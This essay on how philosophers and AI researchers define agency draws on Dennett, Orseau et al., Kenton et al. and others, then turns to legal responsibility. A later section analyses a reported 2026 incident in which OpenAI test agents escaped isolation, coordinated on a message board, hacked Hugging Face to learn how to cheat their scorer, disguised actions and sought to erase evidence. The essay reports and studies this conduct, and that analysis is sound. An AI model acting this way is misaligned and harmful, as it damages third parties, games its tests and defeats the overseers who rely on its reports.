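Daniel Dennett, whose view underlies maximum entropy goal-directedness, called predicting a system from its goals the *intentional stance*. An observer who takes this stance assumes that the system is rational, works out what it believes and wants, and expects it to act accordingly. An observer who takes the *physical stance* predicts the system's behavior from the laws of physics, and one who takes the *design stance* predicts it from what the system's makers built it to do.

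We don't need the intentional stance to predict how a stone falls. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a curve, which Newton's laws predict directly. The stance is more useful for the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A full mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts much of its behavior.

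Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this comparison into a calculation. They call a system a *device* if the best description of it is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent if the best description is a goal that it pursues. If both are equally likely at the start, then after watching the system

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{agent})+P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{device})}$$

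The test case is a triangle moving around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device model assumes that a rule sets the triangle's next move based on its last move and whatever is in front of it, which gives 24 possible situations. The agent model assumes that the triangle wants one of the balloons and usually takes the best route to it. Either model can fit any path if it allows enough exceptions, so the comparison depends on how probable each model made the path in advance. The device model gives the path a lower probability each time the triangle meets a new situation, because the rule could have prescribed any of four moves. The agent model gives it a lower probability because the triangle could want any of the four balloons, and lowers it further with each wrong turn.

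| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 were enough | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. It looked like a device when the agent model allowed only one goal per run, but like an agent when the model allowed occasional changes of goal. An observer who assumed that animals have a single goal might likewise mistake the mice that alternated between food and water for devices.

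The result also depends on which goals the observer considers. A triangle that followed the walls was classified as a device, and Orseau and colleagues suggest that it stops seeming like an agent once we notice the simple rule behind its movements. But staying near a wall was not one of the four goals, so the agent model could not use that goal to explain the triangle's movements. They consider a thermostat a borderline case. "If it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally short, so neither description has much of an advantage.

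### A mouse on the ice

A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe perfectly, and someone who looked only at what the rock does might describe it as trying to stop the water. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Discovering Agents* to argue against criteria for agency based on actual behaviour. They add that such criteria offer little basis for identifying an agent when a system makes only one simple choice, since "it goes right" is already as short as any description of a goal.

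"Discovering Agents" proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world in a different way. A rock in a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can choose to go left or right, but the squares are icy and it slips the wrong way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. The model has three variables: the mouse's choice $D$, the square $X$ where it ends up, and $U$, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Each variable also has a *mechanism*, which determines how that variable depends on the ones before it. The mechanism for $D$ is the mouse's decision rule. For $X$ it is the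 probability $p$ that the mouse goes the way it chose, and for $U$ it is the probability $q$ that the cheese is on the right.

A mouse that chooses to go right gets the cheese with probability $pq+(1-p)(1-q)$. The investigator can change $p$ and $q$, give the mouse time to learn, and see what it does.

| Goes where it meant to ($p$) | Cheese on the right ($q$) | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left | Best choice |
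|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% | Right |

A mouse with a fixed habit of running right would do as well as possible in the first and last rows, and only the two middle rows could expose it. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Hold everything fixed except two variables or mechanisms, vary one of them, and see whether the other changes. Repeat for every pair. The mouse's decision rule responds to changes in both the ice and the cheese, while neither of them responds to the decision rule.
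2. To find decisions, cut a variable off from everything it affects. For example, put the mouse on a random square whatever it chooses, then move the cheese. If its decision rule no longer responds, it had been adapting because of what its choice would bring about, so the choice is a decision.
3. To find goals, cut a different variable off from everything it affects, and see whether the decision rule still responds to that variable's mechanism. If the mouse gets the cheese half the time wherever it ends up, it has no reason to care how slippery the ice is. Its position was therefore only a means. Nothing in the model depends on the cheese, so there is nothing to cut, and the mouse still responds when the cheese moves. Getting the cheese is the goal.
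4. Assign decisions that serve the same goal to the same agent.

In this test, the mouse wants cheese throughout, and the investigator changes which actions will get it the cheese. To test whether a goal governs a system, the investigator instead changes the goal and keeps the world the same.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the right decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose the best option available and don't switch between equally good options without a reason. Real mice don't always behave this way. The mouse also has to be able to find out about each change. If someone moved the cheese for a single trial, without warning, even an ideal mouse would go the wrong way. When a mouse fails to adapt, the procedure alone can't show whether it is learning slowly or acting out of habit.

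### The thermostat and its designer

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room when its thermostat calls for heat. On a cold morning, the room gets colder and the thermostat keeps calling for heat. It never adapts, so it isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But if its designer had known that it would be connected to a cooler, she would have reversed the switch. Taken together, the thermostat and the process that created it would have adapted, so they count as an agent.

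This result reflects a real difference in where the adaptation comes from. Suppose another thermostat runs its heater for a minute every morning, checks whether the room gets warmer or colder, and reverses its switch if necessary. That thermostat would adapt to the rewiring by itself. It still could not adapt if someone moved its sensor outdoors, because it has no way to detect that change.

Most programs trained by reinforcement learning adapt during training if the effects of their actions change, but afterwards their behaviour is fixed, like that of the ordinary thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as the agent, and generally not the finished program. A language model's internal settings usually stay fixed after training too, but it can respond to new information in its context. If told that the "order" button now cancelled orders, the restaurant chain's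 buying agent would presumably stop pressing it.

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, count this kind of response as adaptation. They build on Kenton and colleagues' definition but treat agency as a matter of degree, depending on how a system chooses its actions, how well it represents their consequences and how it adapts. On their account, thermostats still aren't agents, and humans have more agency than language models. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, apply the term more broadly. They describe agency by seven capacities, including planning, learning and autonomy, and see little reason to deny that a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks for dust is an agent, as long as we remember how limited it is.

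These disagreements matter less if everyone says which capacities the machine has. Once someone knows that a vacuum cleaner can learn a map but can't choose a new purpose, they learn little more from being told whether it is an agent.

### What is left once the frame is stated

Kenton and colleagues' procedure can identify different agents and goals depending on which variables the investigator chooses. If the investigator had recorded only which way the mouse chose to go and where it ended up, the procedure would have identified the mouse's position as a goal in itself. Without the cheese in the model, nothing would show that the position was a means to something else.

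In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every judgement about agency depends on choices like this. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to reach that goal. An observer has to make a choice about each of these:

- where to draw the boundary, for instance around the thermostat alone or around the thermostat and the heater
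- which causal variables to use when deciding where an action originates
- what separates a meaningful goal from a trivial one, since even a broken thermostat that always asks for 20 degrees could have the goal of asking for 20 degrees
- which changes in behaviour count as adapting, since a thermostat's output changes with the temperature but its rule stays the same

Together these choices make up a *frame*. Abel and colleagues call them arbitrary, but suggest that we might choose between frames by how well each helps us predict or explain behaviour. They offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof for later.

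Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. They would rather look at how a system processes information. Some systems only react, others have a memory but follow fixed rules, and a third kind changes its own rules in response to what it has done. Only the third kind could be agents, though changing its own rules isn't enough to make a system an agent.

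The objection seems hasty. A woman walking up the aisle of a train may be moving at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the train and 105 relative to the track. Her speed depends on the frame, but it isn't a matter of opinion, and two people who say which frame they are using have nothing left to dispute. Similarly, it is a factual question whether the thermostat would adapt to the rewiring by itself, and also whether it would adapt if its designer is counted as part of the system.

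Physicists can convert a speed measured from the train into one measured from the track, but neither Abel and colleagues nor anyone else has a rule for converting a judgement about agency from one frame to another.

Kagan and colleagues' classification has some of the same problem. They list on/off thermostats among systems that only react and "bang-bang" thermostats among those with a memory, although engineers use these names for much the same device. A thermostat that comes on at 19 degrees and goes off at 21 needs a kind of memory, since at 20 degrees its output depends on which limit it reached last. But someone who counts the position of its switch as an input could call it purely reactive.

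Even after the frame is stated, people can disagree about which one to use, but the choice is less arbitrary than Abel and colleagues suggest, because it usually depends on what the observer wants to know. An engineer called out to a cold house should treat the thermostat alone as the system, because the designer isn't going to adapt it that night. Someone investigating why every thermostat of that model fails in the same way should include the designer. It can still be unclear how far back to go, since the designer worked for a firm where a manager may have chosen the cheaper switch.

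### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software weaknesses. Many of these agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to investigate. They published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

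OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours, over 90% quickly joined in.

Wijk and colleagues infer that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many had tasks that a mistake in the test had made impossible, and were already confident of this, so stealing real solutions would have been of little use. They had also worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they thought the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not included such a check. According to the investigators, agents recognised that the attack was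 outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

The evidence consists mainly of the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning. This was far too much for three people to read in six days at OpenAI's offices, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they were not confident they would have detected any. Wijk called the analysis "very credulous" and said the agents' own reasoning often swayed it, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents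 had disguised, though all the examples the investigators found were small.

These problems weaken the conclusions about motives more than those about collaboration. A credulous reader could easily be misled by an agent's stated reason for joining the attack, but is less likely to be wrong about whether hundreds of agents exchanged messages. The best evidence about motives is that the agents' actions fit their beliefs. They kept working after they had the answers they needed, which makes sense if they expected the scorer to check how they got those answers.

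This comes close to the adaptation that Kenton and colleagues look for, because the agents changed their plans to suit the results they expected. To test this properly, the investigators would need to tell some agents that the scorer checked only the answers, and see whether those agents simply submitted the answers. They couldn't run this test on the main model involved because they had no access to it.

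If each run of a model is an agent, the agents' individual goals explain much of what happened. Each agent's goal was a passing score, and a general way to trick the scorer would have helped all of them. They may therefore be no more a group agent than the striking workers in List's example. One agent declined to take part because it considered the attack malicious.

Agents' willingness to risk their own tasks is better evidence of a group goal. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail but would give the others useful information. Mother Jones describes one agent that wrote "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail. But many of these agents had little to lose. Some had almost used up their budgets, and others thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway because they had already seen the answer.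 Recruiters on the board used how little these agents had to lose as an argument for volunteering.

Kenton and colleagues' test for a goal suggests a way to separate the two explanations. An investigator could convince an agent that nothing the group discovered could improve its score, then see whether the agent kept helping. Agents that expected disqualification were close to this situation, but the group was also looking for ways to erase the evidence against them, so they may still have hoped to benefit.

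The group also had some of the organisation we would expect from an agent. One run, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number, handed out about 10% of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that came from it directly or through others. Agents had shared signals for stopping or vetoing an action, and together they achieved things that no single agent could have. As PHASEONE became less active, other coordinators took over, much as the theatre kept going when its staff changed. But by the morning of 12 July, the runs of all the main coordinators had ended, and activity directed at Hugging Face fell sharply. That might mean the group couldn't survive without them, but activity may also have fallen because many other runs had ended and the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer.

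The causal procedure can't determine whether there was one agent or 700. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it wrongly merges separate agents that share a goal, such as a person and a robot assistant that both want the person to be satisfied. The procedure should treat the 700 as separate if each wanted only its own passing score, but it would merge them if they all wanted the group to succeed, whether or not they had formed a real group.

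OpenAI, together with its models, training methods and the test, could also count as the agent. Its staff would presumably have set up the test differently if they had known what would happen. This doesn't show that OpenAI wanted the attack, just as the designer's ability to reverse a switch doesn't show that she wanted a cold house. Training that taught the models to chase high scores might explain why so many separate runs behaved alike, but the investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

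On the available evidence, the individual runs are the strongest candidates for agents. There are also signs that the group is an agent, but to tell whether it is one, we would need to know what the runs did when helping the group could not benefit them. Deciding which of them count as agents does not determine who should pay for the damage.

### Who answers for what a machine does

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for *meaningful human control* of an autonomous system. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its situation. The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

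Tracking is similar to governing, except that it is people's reasons that have to make a difference. A lift that stops when someone is standing in its doors can satisfy this condition without an operator. A guard who has to approve 300 alarms an hour, however, may have no real control over any of them.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not meet the tracking condition. They recognised a good reason not to attack, and most of them attacked anyway. The tracing condition is harder to assess. The person who started the test may not have known what the agents could do together, and the people who trained the models may not have known how the test worked. If no one knew both, the condition is not met, even though many people contributed.

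The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns that in such cases the blame tends to fall on the nearest human, who may have had little control. She calls this person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but decided they had no basis for charging Uber. The driver was partly at fault, since she had been looking at her phone, but Uber had decided how the car would brake, how many people would be in it and how closely to supervise them. Elish's point applies even when the nearest human is partly at fault, because that person's fault can distract attention from other people's.

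Blaming the machine would also protect its makers. They currently have little legal opportunity to do this, because no major legal system treats an AI system as a person that can be sued or convicted. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that "agency" means something different in law than in computer science. A legal agent is a person who acts for someone else, with that person's authority. Under the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, a computer program can't be an agent in this sense and is only an instrument of whoever uses it.

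Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a discount for bereaved passengers after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay damages because it was responsible for all the information on its website. The tribunal therefore didn't have to decide what, if anything, the chatbot wanted. California has since passed a law that stops people who develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

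Crimes that require intent are harder to prosecute. British and American hacking laws generally apply to people who knowingly or intentionally gain access without permission. If nobody at OpenAI intended the attack, it would be hard to convict anyone of hacking, and the agents' written admission that the attack was outside their task would not prove that any person intended it. A civil negligence claim would not require intent. It would depend partly on whether OpenAI should have foreseen the harm, so the machines' agency could matter. A company that knows its agents find new routes when it blocks old ones will have trouble arguing that it could not have expected them to get out.
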